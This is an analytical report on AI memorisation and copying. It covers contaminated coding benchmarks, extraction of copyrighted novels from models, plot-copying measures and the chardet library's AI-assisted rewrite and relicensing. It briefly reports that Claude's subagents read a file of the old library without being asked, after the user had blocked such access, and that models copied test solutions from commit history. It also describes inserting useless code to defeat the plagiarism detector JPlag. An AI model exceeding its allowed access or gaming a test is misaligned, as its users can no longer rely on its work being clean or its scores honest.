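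DeepSeek-R1's 29% is barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Reddy M and Karmakar attribute this to an unusual form of memorisation, but a fault in how they prompted the model or read its answers seems more likely. The breakdown by subject also doesn't match the table, because it starts from an average of 66.0% instead of 61.5%. Its falls of nearly 20 points for law and ethics should therefore be read with caution.

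The study also tested whether models could restore missing parts of the questions. When the researchers hid one wrong answer option, five of the six models reproduced its exact wording 13% to 21% of the time. This is useful evidence of memorisation because the wording of a wrong option is fairly arbitrary, like a function name, although some options are easy to guess from the others. The headline figure, that 72.5% of questions showed signs of memorisation, is much weaker evidence. A question could count because a model supplied a single missing word, and the researchers compared this with picking a word at random, even though a model could complete a sentence such as "water boils at 100 degrees" from general knowledge.

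A better design would also reword questions that are too new for the models to have seen. Any drop in scores on those questions would measure the effect of rewording itself. Chen and colleagues ran a control of this kind for SWE-bench Verified. They reworded the issues, renamed the projects' files and functions, reordered the code, and rewrote parts of it without changing what it did. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might be renamed `LedgerSuite`.

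Rewording the issue alone lowered scores by 0 to 2 points, renaming alone by 6.0 to 7.4, and all the changes together by 6.0 to 14.4. On 110 tasks created after the release of GPT-5.4 mini, that model solved 17.3% both before and after the changes, which suggests that the changes did not simply make the tasks harder. But 17.3% is only 19 tasks, and a drop proportional to the one on SWE-bench Verified would have been four or five tasks, which chance could hide. The researchers also ran this control on only one model.

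Even a real fall in score after renaming could come from familiarity with Django rather than a memorised fix. A programmer who has used Django for years would also be slower if someone renamed everything in it. A stable score doesn't prove that a model is uncontaminated either, because what a model learns from one wording can carry over to another, as it did in Yang and colleagues' experiment.

### Detecting contamination from a model's behaviour

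An auditor can also look for signs of memorization in how a model answers, such as repetition or unusual confidence. *Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 solve nine SWE-bench Verified tasks, including the three in OpenAI's examples, five times each in separate sessions. The model wrote each of the two Django fixes identically all five times, within a few seconds and with no analysis. It wrote five different Astropy fixes, none of which passed the tests.

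The Astropy result shows that reciting part of a project's code when asked is different from using it to solve a task, although OpenAI had put its questions to an earlier Claude model. The Django results are harder to interpret. The correct fixes are very short, and a model set to choose the most probable word each time may well repeat a short, obvious answer. The solution can also appear in the issue's text or comments, as it did for about a third of successful patches in earlier research that Song cites. Song's comparison tasks were ones that models usually fail, so the test may have separated easy tasks from hard ones instead of remembered tasks from new ones.

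Many other detectors use the probabilities that a model gives to its words, on the assumption that these will be higher for questions it has seen. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten detectors on models that they had contaminated by training them on worked answers to half of the questions in six maths and science benchmarks. The detectors had to tell these questions from the other half. They were scored by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random seen question a higher score than a random unseen one, so guessing would give 50%.

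After this training, the best of the ten detectors reached 89.1% on a model built from Qwen2.5, while half were close to chance. The researchers then gave the model a short period of reinforcement learning on clean questions, rewarding correct answers. The best score fell to 80.1%, and the other nine detectors scored between 44% and 61%. The contaminated model still scored 5 points higher on the benchmarks than a clean model that had gone through the same steps.

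In another experiment, Wang and colleagues contaminated four models that were already good at reasoning. Their average scores rose by 3 to 12 points, but the best detector averaged only 58.7%. The models had become more confident about the unseen questions too, so there was little difference left to detect.

These models were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and commercial systems may behave differently. An outside auditor would find detection harder than the researchers did, because the researchers knew that exactly half the questions were contaminated and could read the models' probabilities. Most commercial systems don't reveal those probabilities, and the best detector requires data similar to the training data. A negative result from such a detector is therefore weak evidence that a reasoning model is uncontaminated.

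### Where the benchmarks stand in late 2026

When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, but the recommendation lasted less than five months. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied solutions from a project's commit history (its record of past changes). The models looked up these solutions during the test, so even a model with clean training data could have done the same.

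In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score about 70%, so by this estimate at least 10 points of the 80.3% came from broken tasks. Some broken tasks have tests so lax that incomplete fixes pass. Others have tests that require details the task doesn't state. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong about an independent audit, observes that such tests reward models for having memorised the programmers' class names.

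Developers have continued to report both benchmarks, with warnings. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) quotes a note beside GPT-5.5's score on Pro that "labs have noted evidence of memorization", and a footnote in which Anthropic reports that its own screening had flagged some problems in both. Newer tests are replacing them in some rankings. Artificial Analysis switched to DeepSWE, and Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) scores solutions against detailed criteria, a method that open-source maintainers developed for its predecessor. The best model on it, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. Detailed criteria may reduce the reward for knowing an unstated name, but they don't show whether a model has seen the code before.

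Ganhotra proposes that every published score come with an audit trail listing the benchmark's known faults, the unstated requirements in its tests, the checks for leakage, and a separate score for any cleaner subset of tasks. OpenAI did not publish task-by-task results for either of its audits, so other developers can't use them to recalculate their own scores.

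## Fiction: copied wording, copied plots and original phrasing

An unusual function name in a model's output can show that the model has seen the original program. Novels contain many more such arbitrary details, including sentences, character names and plot twists, so they offer more ways to recognise copying. However, a story can follow a novel's plot without repeating any of its sentences, and a story full of familiar phrases may not derive from any particular book. Researchers have measured wording, plot and original phrasing separately, and the same story can score high on one and zero on another.

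### How much of a book a model can reproduce

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers have used as training data. Anyone can download an open-weight model and calculate the exact probability it assigns to a given continuation.

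The matching rule works on passages of 100 tokens. A program gives the model the first 50 and calculates the probability *p* that it would continue with exactly the next 50:

$$p=\prod_{t=51}^{100}\Pr(z_t\mid z_1,\dots,z_{t-1})$$

Here *z_t* is the token at position *t*. A passage counts as extracted if *p* is at least 0.1%, so the model would produce the exact text at least once in 1,000 tries on average. This threshold is strict because *p* is a product of 50 probabilities. To reach it, the model has to give the correct tokens an average probability of about 87%. If it gave each one 50%, *p* would be about one in a million billion.

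The program then moves ten characters along the book and repeats the test. For *The Great Gatsby*, this produces about 27,000 overlapping passages. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one extracted continuation.

The researchers ran two kinds of negative control. They tested Meta's Llama models, which had Books3 in their training data, on books published after that training ended. For one of these books, the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, no continuation came within a factor of a trillion of the threshold, except the copyright notice and popular quotations. They also tested Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books. From a book of essays by Ta-Nehisi Coates, it could reproduce only famous quotations, such as a passage from the King James Bible. A 50-token match is therefore good evidence that the model saw the words somewhere, but not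 always in the book under test.

Most books had coverage below 2%, even in the models that memorised most, but the exceptions had much higher coverage. The table shows coverage of two novels at thresholds stricter than 0.1%. Richard Kadrey, the author of *Sandman Slim*, is a plaintiff in a copyright case against Meta.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, *p* ≥ 1% | Same book, *p* ≥ 50% | *Sandman Slim*, *p* ≥ 1% | Same book, *p* ≥ 50% |
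|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, but its coverage of *The Alchemist* was about 49%, so a low average does not show how much of a particular book a model can reproduce. Models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba had coverage of 4% to 6% for the same book.

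Every coverage test gives the model the 50 tokens that come before the passage, so high coverage alone does not show that someone could extract the whole book. Cooper and colleagues therefore gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first six tokens of the *Harry Potter* book and let it continue from its own output, adding chapter headings where it stopped. The model generated a near-exact copy of all 304 pages, with a word-by-word similarity of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the differences were in formatting or spelling, such as "Mom" for "Mum".

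*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) reports that the same procedure produced hundreds of pages of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* nearly word for word but failed to reproduce *Sandman Slim*. Given the first few sentences of *Sandman Slim*, the model wrote a different continuation, but it named the narrator James Stark and nicknamed him Sandman Slim. Neither name was in the prompt. A test of wording would score this output close to zero, although the names almost certainly came from the novel or from something written about it.

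A failed extraction is also weak evidence that a model has not memorised a text. When Cooper and colleagues supplied 800 tokens of context instead of 50, coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80%.

### Allowing for small changes in wording

Exact matching misses a copy that differs from the original by a single comma. Lemley and Cooper note that many apparent failures to extract a passage were near-verbatim copies of it. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, also counts continuations close to the original.

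For book-length output, *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) uses a measure called near-verbatim recall. A program finds blocks of words that match the book exactly and in the same order. It joins blocks separated by no more than two words and drops any shorter than 20 words. It then joins the remaining blocks across gaps of up to ten words and drops any shorter than 100. The recall is the number of matching words left, *m*, divided by the length of the book, |*B*|:

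$$\text{near-verbatim recall}=\frac{m}{|B|}$$

If an output matches 60 words of an 80,000-word novel, changes one word and matches the next 70, the program joins the two stretches into a block with 130 matching words. The recall is then 130/80,000, or about 0.16%. If 30 new words separated the stretches, the program wouldn't join them, and each would be too short to count, so the recall would be zero.

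This rule makes false alarms unlikely, since two writers will not arrive at the same 100 words by chance. But it misses short extracts, passages that the model reproduces out of order, and any retelling in new words.

### Counting shared events and names

Copyright can protect more than wording. In 2025, for example, a US judge refused to dismiss a claim about ChatGPT's summary of *A Game of Thrones*. *COPYBENCH* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early benchmark for both copied wording and copied plots.

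To measure literal copying, they gave a model 200 words from one of 16 novels and compared its continuation with the novel's next 50 words. The score was ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. In its usual form, the score is

$$\text{ROUGE-L}=\frac{2\times\text{length of the longest shared sequence}}{|A|+|B|}$$

where |*A*| and |*B*| are the lengths of the two texts in words. The edited copy of the Varn bridge story shares a sequence of 23 words with the newspaper's version, so it scores 46/(24 + 25), or 0.94. The independent radio report scores 0.50 and the paraphrase 0.17. CopyBench counts a score above 0.8 as literal copying, so only the edited copy would qualify.

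To measure non-literal copying, the researchers chose 118 novels with plot summaries in CliffsNotes, a series of study guides. GPT-4 picked out twenty significant events from each summary, and the researchers collected the characters' names. They gave each model the beginning of a story based on one of the events and asked it to write an original story. A smaller language model checked the story for each event, and a program searched for the names, ignoring any in the prompt. A story counted as event copying if it contained more than five of the events, and as character copying if it contained more than three of the characters.

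| Model | Literal copying | Event copying | Character copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.4% | 4.0% | 10.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.5% | 6.9% | 15.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.4% | 3.4% | 4.5% |

The larger models copied more in every column. Llama 3 8B almost never reproduced a passage but used a novel's characters in 4.5% of its stories. GPT-4 Turbo copied less wording than GPT-3.5 Turbo but more plot, so a test of wording and a test of events would rank the two models in opposite orders. These models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

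The name search agreed closely with human readers, but the event check was less accurate. Its recall was 0.87 and its precision was 0.68, so the readers could not find nearly a third of the events it reported. Only 0.2% of Llama 2 7B's stories crossed the five-event threshold, which suggests that false reports alone seldom push a story over it.

A larger problem is that the benchmark has no comparison with novels the models could not have read. The prompt supplies the beginning of an event, and a writer who had never seen the novel might continue it in a similar way. The event rates therefore measure similarity and are weaker evidence of derivation than the controlled tests of wording.

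### Safeguards that change only the wording

Chen, Asai and colleagues also tested several ways to reduce copying. One was MemFree decoding, a filter that checks each token as the model writes and rejects any that would complete a run of words from the protected text. Another was a standing instruction to avoid copying existing literary works. They also tested a version of the model whose developer had trained it further to follow instructions. These are the results for Llama 3 70B:

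| Version | Literal copying | Event copying | Character copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.5% | 6.9% | 15.6% |
| With MemFree decoding | 0.6% | 7.2% | 15.5% |
| With an instruction not to copy | 11.0% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained to follow instructions | 0.2% | 1.2% | 4.2% |

MemFree removed nearly all the literal copying but left the copied plots and characters unchanged, since a model can change its wording and continue the same scene. Instructing the model not to copy had little effect, perhaps because it can't identify which of its sentences came from a book.

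The further training reduced all three kinds of copying, so safeguards can reduce the copying of plots as well as wording, but the effect varied between models. In Mixtral 8x7B, such training cut literal copying from 1.0% to 0.1%, while event copying rose from 1.3% to 2.0%. That rise amounts to about a dozen stories out of 1,770 and could be chance. The developers of the Llama and Mixtral models did not publish the data they used for this training, so outsiders cannot tell which part of it reduced the copying.

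### Detecting reworded fiction

Later detectors have also done better on wording than on plot. In *ISACL*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) tried to predict copying before a model writes anything. They trained a small classifier on the model's internal states, the long lists of numbers it computes when it reads a prompt, to predict whether the continuation would closely match the original book.

They ranked the continuations by ROUGE-L and tested whether the classifier could tell the top 30% from the bottom 30%. With the original passage as a reference, the classifier was right 94% of the time for Llama 3.1 70B and 77% of the time for the 8-billion-parameter version. Leaving out the middle 40% made the task easier than it would be in practice.

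For reworded stories, based on the CopyBench test of events and characters, the classifier's accuracy ranged from 47% to 63%, when guessing would give 50%. The test set was small, probably about 90 stories, so most of these scores are indistinguishable from guessing. The labels may partly explain the low accuracy, because the researchers again sorted the stories by shared words, and a story that followed a novel's plot in new language could have ended up in the "low" group. The experiment shows that this classifier failed on reworded fiction, but internal states may still contain signs of a copied plot.

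In the same study, Llama 3.1 70B's continuations of books published in 2025, which serve as a control for wording, had an average ROUGE-L of 0.11, and none scored above 0.20. A score of 0.8 on an older novel is therefore very unlikely to be coincidence.

*Copyright Detective*, by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), is an interactive tool for collecting evidence of copying. It reports several scores, from exact matching to similarity of meaning, but the researchers say that it primarily detects verbatim reproduction. They had several models each make 1,000 attempts at reproducing the first 300 words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Kimi K2's scores ranged from 0 to 1, so an auditor who asked once could have concluded either that the model had memorised the passage perfectly or that it had never seen it. If a model reproduces a passage in 2% of its attempts, an auditor who makes 100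 requests has about an 87% chance of seeing it at least once.

The tool also tests models with factual questions about a book, such as what the Two Minutes Hate is in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. A correct answer shows that a model has information about the novel, but that information could have come from a study guide or a review. Answering a question about a plot is also different from using that plot in a new story.

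### A novel's own plot and its genre's stock elements

A copied plot is harder to prove than a copied sentence because many stories in a genre share the same events. Lawyers call such stock elements *scènes à faire*, and copyright doesn't protect them.

Suppose a novel has six main events. An orphan learns that she has magical powers, goes to a school for magicians, makes two loyal friends and loses her mentor. She then discovers that a teacher has locked her mother's voice inside a clock, and frees it by persuading a whole town to lie about the time. Another author who has never read the novel writes a story with the same first four events. A language model trained on the novel writes a story set on a ship, with new names, in which a voice is trapped in a clock and the crew free it by lying about the time.

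The independent story scores four out of six on an event count, and the retelling scores two. Both score zero on near-verbatim recall. Neither measure identifies the retelling as the story that took the novel's own idea.

CopyBench has this weakness because it counts every event equally. One remedy would be to weight events by rarity, as BM25 weights words. For example, each of the four stock events might occur in 300 of 1,000 novels in the genre, and each of the clock events in one. If an event's weight is the natural logarithm of total novels divided by matching novels, each stock event gets 1.2 and each clock event 6.9. The independent story would then score 4.8 and the retelling 13.8. This weighting would require compiling event lists for many novels in each genre.

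Character names separate the two cases better, because most are arbitrary. But CopyBench accepts a first name alone as a match, so "Ron" counts as much as "Dumbledore". Requiring more than three characters' names to match reduces the risk of coincidence. The test would miss a model that changes every name, like the one that moved the clock story to a ship.

Scharrenberg and Sun (2026), in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, tried to build the distinction into the measurement. Their framework, PSALM, uses a language model to assess ten features that they consider relevant under EU copyright law. Six concern similarity in writing style, narrative voice, character, plot, scenes and the fictional world. The other four concern possible defences, including parody, quotation and stock elements. The model compares two texts on several aspects of each feature, then chooses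 one of five levels from 0 (clearly different) to 1 (near-identical).

The instructions for plot require the judge to give specific chains of cause and effect more weight than generic developments. For characters, distinctive traits count for much more than roles such as mentor or villain. A judge that followed these instructions would rank the clock retelling above the independent school story.

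The experiments do not show whether it would. Scharrenberg and Sun tested the judge on each feature with five purpose-made pairs of texts, one for each level of the scale. The judge's score was close to the intended one at least 92% of the time. The judge can therefore apply the scale to clear examples, but the researchers acknowledge that legal experts still need to validate the link between the scores and infringement.

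They then trained a small Llama model on about 500 passages from Dutch literature written before 1900, in modern Dutch and English translations. On one set of English passages, the average score for style rose from 0.18 to 1.00, the score for content, such as plot and character, rose from 0.21 to 0.99, and word overlap rose from 0.05 to 1.00, so the model was reproducing the passages word for word. Scharrenberg and Sun interpret the style and content scores as copying of style beyond verbatim memorisation. But a verbatim copy has the same style and plot as its source, so these scores add nothing to the word-matching result.

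A later stage of the experiment, in which the researchers used unlearning to make the models forget some of the passages, is more informative. Exact copies disappeared, but the scores for style and voice stayed at about 0.25 to 0.35, above those of the original models. Part of this gap may come from the prompts. The original models received abstract themes, while the later versions received the training questions, which mentioned characters, settings or events from the source. Details like these would bring any writer's scene closer to the source.

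The score for stock elements stayed between about 0.5 and 0.67 for both the original models and those that copied whole passages. It rates how generic the texts are overall, so it doesn't identify which of their shared events are stock, and PSALM doesn't subtract it from the plot score. Testing whether the framework separates a novel's own plot from its genre would require pairs of independent novels in the same genre, and retellings of those novels with the names and setting changed.

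The same control would help with other headline figures. *Rethinking Literary Plagiarism in LLMs through the Lens of Copyright Laws* (Tan, Duan and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to compare AI output with famous books and reported a similarity of 78.72%. Its prompts were carefully crafted to obtain content from those books, so a high score was likely. To interpret it, a reader would need to know what score the same model gives two unrelated novels about, say, a murder in a country house.

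### Original phrasing measured against the web

Another approach doesn't require a suspected source book. *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (2024) introduced the Creativity Index, which measures how much of a text someone could rebuild by joining snippets that already exist on the web. An algorithm called DJ Search finds the snippets, including near-verbatim matches.

A simplified calculation shows the idea. Take this invented 20-word sentence:

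> At the end of the day, the lighthouse keeper salted her letters so that the sea would not read them.

Suppose the only run of five or more words found online is "at the end of the day". The other 14 words then count as new, so the sentence is 70% original. If runs of three words count, a search might also find "the lighthouse keeper", "so that the sea" and "would not read them". Only "salted her letters" is left, so the sentence is 15% original. The result depends heavily on the minimum length, as it does with checkers that count matching strings.

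The index measures something different from the tests of wording and plot. A writer can get a low score by assembling a story from clichés without copying any one book, so a low score doesn't identify a source. A story with a copied plot can still score high. For example, the clock story moved to a ship could be written entirely in new sentences.

Comparisons between people and models must account for when each text was written. The opening line of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* appears on many web pages, but Orwell's wording was new in 1949. A fair search would have to exclude pages that quote the text being tested. The choice of human writers also matters, since some may have plagiarised, as Aerni and colleagues found among film reviewers.

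Rare phrasing is also not necessarily creative. "Letters the salted of keeper sea" probably appears nowhere on the web, but it is nonsense. "She closed the door" appears in thousands of stories and may still be the right sentence for a scene. To test whether high scores go with creativity, researchers have to have readers who haven't seen the scores judge the phrases for sense and effect as well as novelty.

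## A software library rewritten by an AI: low similarity, disputed independence

A program can do the same job as an older one in new code, much as a story can follow a novel's plot in new sentences. Whether the new program derives from the old one can determine which licence applies. This question arose in March 2026 over chardet, a Python library that detects the character encoding of text. Its maintainer rewrote it with an AI coding tool, measured almost no similarity between the old and new code, and changed the licence. The library's original author said the maintainer had no right to relicense it.

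### The licence change

Mark Pilgrim wrote chardet in 2006 by porting Mozilla's encoding detector from C++ to Python. The library carried the GNU Lesser General Public License (LGPL), which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to keep the same licence. Pilgrim withdrew from the internet in 2011, and Dan Blanchard has maintained chardet since 2012. The LGPL kept chardet out of Python's standard library. Blanchard wrote in 2021 that "we don't really have a way to relicense it" (Corbet, 2026, *The relicensing of chardet*).

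In late February 2026 Blanchard rewrote chardet in five days with Claude. chardet's *Changelog* (2026) dates the new version, 7.0.0, to 2 March. This release kept the old name and interface, ran up to 41 times faster than version 6.0.0, and came out under the MIT licence, which allows almost any reuse, including in closed-source products.

Pilgrim reappeared on 4 March to object. Willison (2026), in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*, quotes both sides. Pilgrim argued that the claim of a complete rewrite was irrelevant, because the maintainers had "ample exposure to the originally licensed code". Blanchard admitted the exposure but said that keeping programmers away from the original code is "a means to an end, not the end itself", and that he could show by measurement that the new code was independent. His main evidence came from JPlag, a tool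 universities use to find copied programming assignments. It found a maximum similarity of 1.29% between version 7.0.0 and its predecessor.

### How JPlag compares two programs

JPlag uses a method called greedy string tiling, which *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion* (2024) describes as covering one program's tokens with runs taken from the other. It works in four steps:

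1. JPlag turns each program into a sequence of tokens that stand for structural elements, such as an assignment or the start of a loop. It discards names, comments and layout.
2. It finds the longest run of tokens that both programs share and marks it as covered.
3. It repeats the search on the remaining tokens until no shared run reaches a minimum length, which is 12 tokens for Python by default.
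4. It divides the number of covered tokens by the size of the programs.

If *m* tokens are covered and the programs have |*A*| and |*B*| tokens, the two scores that Blanchard reported are

$$\text{average}=\frac{2m}{|A|+|B|},\qquad \text{maximum}=\frac{m}{\min(|A|,|B|)}$$

Take this invented function, which adds up the cost of repairing a bridge's cracked beams and caps the total:

```python
def repair_cost(beams, price, limit):
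    total = 0
    for beam in beams:
        if beam.cracked:
            cost = beam.length * price
            total = total + cost
    if total > limit:
        total = limit
    return total
```

With a simplified set of tokens, it becomes a sequence of 13: DEF, ASSIGN, FOR, IF, ASSIGN, ASSIGN, END-IF, END-FOR, IF, ASSIGN, END-IF, RETURN, END-DEF. Someone who renames every variable, so that `beams` becomes `items` and `total` becomes `s`, leaves this sequence unchanged. Someone who keeps the names can still write the same calculation differently:

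```python
def repair_cost(beams, price, limit):
    return min(limit, price * sum(b.length for b in beams if b.cracked))
```

This version has only five tokens: DEF, RETURN, CALL, CALL, END-DEF.

| Change to the original | Tokens | Longest shared run | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every name replaced | 13 | 13 | 100% |
| Useless call `len(beams)` added at the start of the first `if` block | 14 | 9 | 0% |
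| Rewritten as a single expression | 5 | 1 | 0% |

The rewritten version has the same names, formula and results, and a person would probably notice the resemblance at once. The useless call avoids detection by splitting the 13-token match into runs of four and nine tokens, both below the minimum match length.

Sağlam and Schmid (2025), in *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI*, describe an earlier automated attack that inserted useless statements throughout a program and pushed the similarity between a copy and its source below the average for unrelated student solutions. They tested one defence that removes useless statements and restores the order of rearranged ones, and another that joins neighbouring matches across small gaps. The defences widened the median gap between copies and unrelated programs by up to 99.65 percentage points against insertion, but by at most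 19 points against AI rewriting.

### What chardet's score shows

Blanchard, in *chardet rewrite controversy*, later published JPlag results for the library's whole history, with a slightly different maximum of 1.30% for the disputed release. Some of them are:

| Versions compared | Average similarity | Maximum similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1.0 and 5.2.0 | 99.08% | 99.11% |
| 2.3.0 and 3.0.0 | 36.51% | 44.49% |
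| 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 | 3.30% | 80.05% |
| 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.04% | 1.30% |
| 1.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.50% | 0.65% |

The average similarity is misleading here. Version 6.0.0 carried over the detection code of 5.2.0, and Blanchard accepts that it was a derivative. Yet the two average only 3.30%, because 6.0.0 added about 250,000 lines of generated language data, which enlarged the denominator. The maximum similarity is fairer because it divides by the size of the smaller program. For version 7.0.0, it represents 47 matched tokens out of about 3,600.

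Those 47 tokens fall into three matches. One pairs two unrelated lists of imports, and another pairs the standard code for setting up a command-line tool. In the third, JPlag matched a list of language codes with a series of variables set to false. None of this looks like copying, so the result is good evidence that version 7.0.0 is not a lightly disguised edit of 6.0.0.

A low similarity score is weak evidence that the new code is independent. Moumoula and colleagues cite the chardet dispute as the reason for their study of AI agents that rewrite programs with the original at hand. When they asked for a ground-up redesign of six Python projects, 22 of 54 rewrites (41%) scored no higher than 10.5%, the highest similarity between rewrites of different projects. If independent programs always scored that low, a low score would raise a 50% probability of independence to only 71%.

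None of the 54 rewrites scored as low as chardet. On the researchers' measure, which averages the similarity in each direction, chardet would score about 0.7%, and their lowest rewrite scored 1.8%. But the median score between rewrites of different projects was 3.0%, so differences at this level probably reflect how much boilerplate two programs share. Most of the projects in the study also rely heavily on other people's machine-learning libraries, whereas chardet's value lies in its own algorithms.

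The study also found that the same agent with the same prompt can produce very different scores. Three attempts by Claude to rewrite one project scored 48.2%, 2.2% and 38.7%. For every combination of project and agent, at least one of three attempts scored below 25%. A developer could therefore run an agent several times and publish only the version with the lowest score. Blanchard published the transcripts of his sessions, so readers can check how he arrived at his version.

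Blanchard also ran a tool that traces each line of code to the person who wrote it, and it attributed no lines of version 7.0.0 to Pilgrim. That rules out verbatim copying of Pilgrim's lines, but the tool would not detect a paraphrase.

Comparing the programs' designs is more useful, because a close paraphrase would probably keep the old organisation. Version 6.0.0 ran many detectors in parallel, each with its own running confidence score. Version 7.0.0 passes the text through 12 stages, most of which either give an answer or narrow the list of candidates. Blanchard made this comparison himself, but anyone can check it against the public code.

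### How much of the old code the rewrite could draw on

Blanchard knew the old code thoroughly. He says this was one reason he used Claude, since people would have doubted that code he wrote himself was independent.

Claude, too, had almost certainly been exposed to chardet, by training on the library itself or on detailed descriptions of it. When Blanchard asked it to describe chardet from memory, it explained in considerable detail how the old detectors worked, although it got the class hierarchy wrong and left out several detectors. Other models could similarly recall known bug fixes in SWE-bench Verified.

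In his first reply to Pilgrim, Blanchard said that he had started in an empty repository "with no access to the old source tree". The transcripts show that he blocked Claude's attempts to open his copy of the old library on the first day, but later told it to consult three old files, mostly or entirely his own work, for facts such as which languages use which encodings. Two days after Claude had written the detection engine, its subagents (helper processes that it starts itself) read another old file, `universaldetector.py`, in full without being asked, to find out how some of the old interface's options behaved.

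That file probably left a trace in the new version. According to Blanchard's log, the subagents extracted a table mapping older encoding names to newer ones. Another similarity tool, Copydetect, later found a table of encoding equivalents in both `universaldetector.py` and the new code. Blanchard argues that the table consists of facts any such library would need, and he may well be right about copyright. But if this is the table the subagents extracted, it came from the old file, and JPlag's three matches do not include it.

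Blanchard also required the new version to keep the old public functions and score well on the test files. Ronacher, a programmer who admits to bias because he had long wanted a different licence for chardet, says the rewrite worked only from the interface and the test suite. Even if so, the new program had to accept the same inputs and give mostly the same answers, so some resemblance was unavoidable.

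Moumoula and colleagues measured how much resemblance a shared task can produce. One of the researchers wrote a new version of each of the study's six projects from a specification, without copying the original. These versions kept 49.7% of the original's distinctive details, such as function names and constants, compared with 44.5% for the AI rewrites. Such details therefore couldn't separate rewrites from independent work. However, the researcher had read all the originals, so Pilgrim could object to these "independent" versions as he did to the chardet rewrite.

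### Clean-room development

Clean-room development is the established way to replace a program without copying it. One team studies the original and writes a specification of what it does. Another team, which never sees the original code, writes a new program from the specification. Compaq used this method in 1982 to clone the BIOS, the built-in start-up software of IBM's personal computer.

Clean-room development depends on proof that the programmers had no access to the original code. Programs that must respond to the same commands in the same way are likely to be similar in places. If records show that the programmers never saw the original, those similarities must come from the specification, the task or chance. A clean-room program can therefore be independent despite a high JPlag score. If the programmers were not kept apart from the original code, a low score does not prove that their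 program is independent.

Corbet argues that if a language model translated chardet into the programming language Lisp, similarity would be low, but most people would still call the result a derived work. Pilgrim's Python version of chardet was itself a port of Mozilla's C++ code and inherited its licence.

The lack of a clean room doesn't prove Pilgrim's case either, since a programmer who knows an old program can still write a new one. Blanchard points out that no law requires clean-room development, which serves mainly as evidence if a dispute reaches court. The legal question is whether protected expression from the old code survives in the new. Richard Fontana, a co-author of the LGPL's third version, wrote that nobody, including Pilgrim, had identified any. Meeker writes in *The Chardet Controversy* that Fontana is probably right about copyright, and calls the rewrite one of the more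 conscientious clean-room efforts she has seen.

Developers using an AI agent can enforce part of the clean-room separation by keeping the original out of the agent's workspace and saving the session logs, but they cannot remove the original from an existing model's training data. Moumoula and colleagues say that anyone who claims an agent's work is clean-room should state this limit.

The limit matters less for programs whose source code was never public. In Walled Culture's *As predicted, it’s happening* (2026), a developer describes using Claude Opus 5.5 to build "clean-room" replacements for seven Adobe applications, including Photoshop. A model is much less likely to have trained on Adobe's code than on chardet's, although it could still reproduce the applications' look and behaviour.

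### GitHub Copilot's filter for public code

GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, addresses a narrower problem with a filter that lets users block suggestions matching public code. According to GitHub's documentation, the filter checks each suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters in all, for matches or near matches in public code on GitHub. Unlike JPlag, it doesn't need a suspected source, because it automatically searches a very large collection.

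At that length the filter can catch a verbatim copy of a short function, such as the bridge-repair example, which has 168 characters without its indentation. A common block of set-up code can be just as long, so a match doesn't prove copying. Very short copies can escape, especially if the surrounding code is new. The two-line Django fix that GPT-5.2 reproduced, for example, has fewer than 50 characters.

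The filter also compares the code as written, so renaming every variable would probably defeat it, though it may still catch near matches after lighter changes. JPlag would catch the renamed function, but neither tool would catch the single-expression version. A suggestion that passes the filter could still paraphrase code the model was trained on, and the filter doesn't record what that code was. It reduces the risk of verbatim copying but could not have settled the dispute over chardet.

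### After the release

On 24 March Blanchard changed the licence again, from MIT to 0BSD, which, unlike MIT, doesn't require people to keep the copyright notice. Fontana had questioned whether anyone could hold copyright in code written almost entirely by an AI, and the new licence made that question less important. The changelog now describes version 7.0.0 as 0BSD-licensed, although it came out under MIT. Pilgrim wanted the LGPL restored, and the change did not do that.

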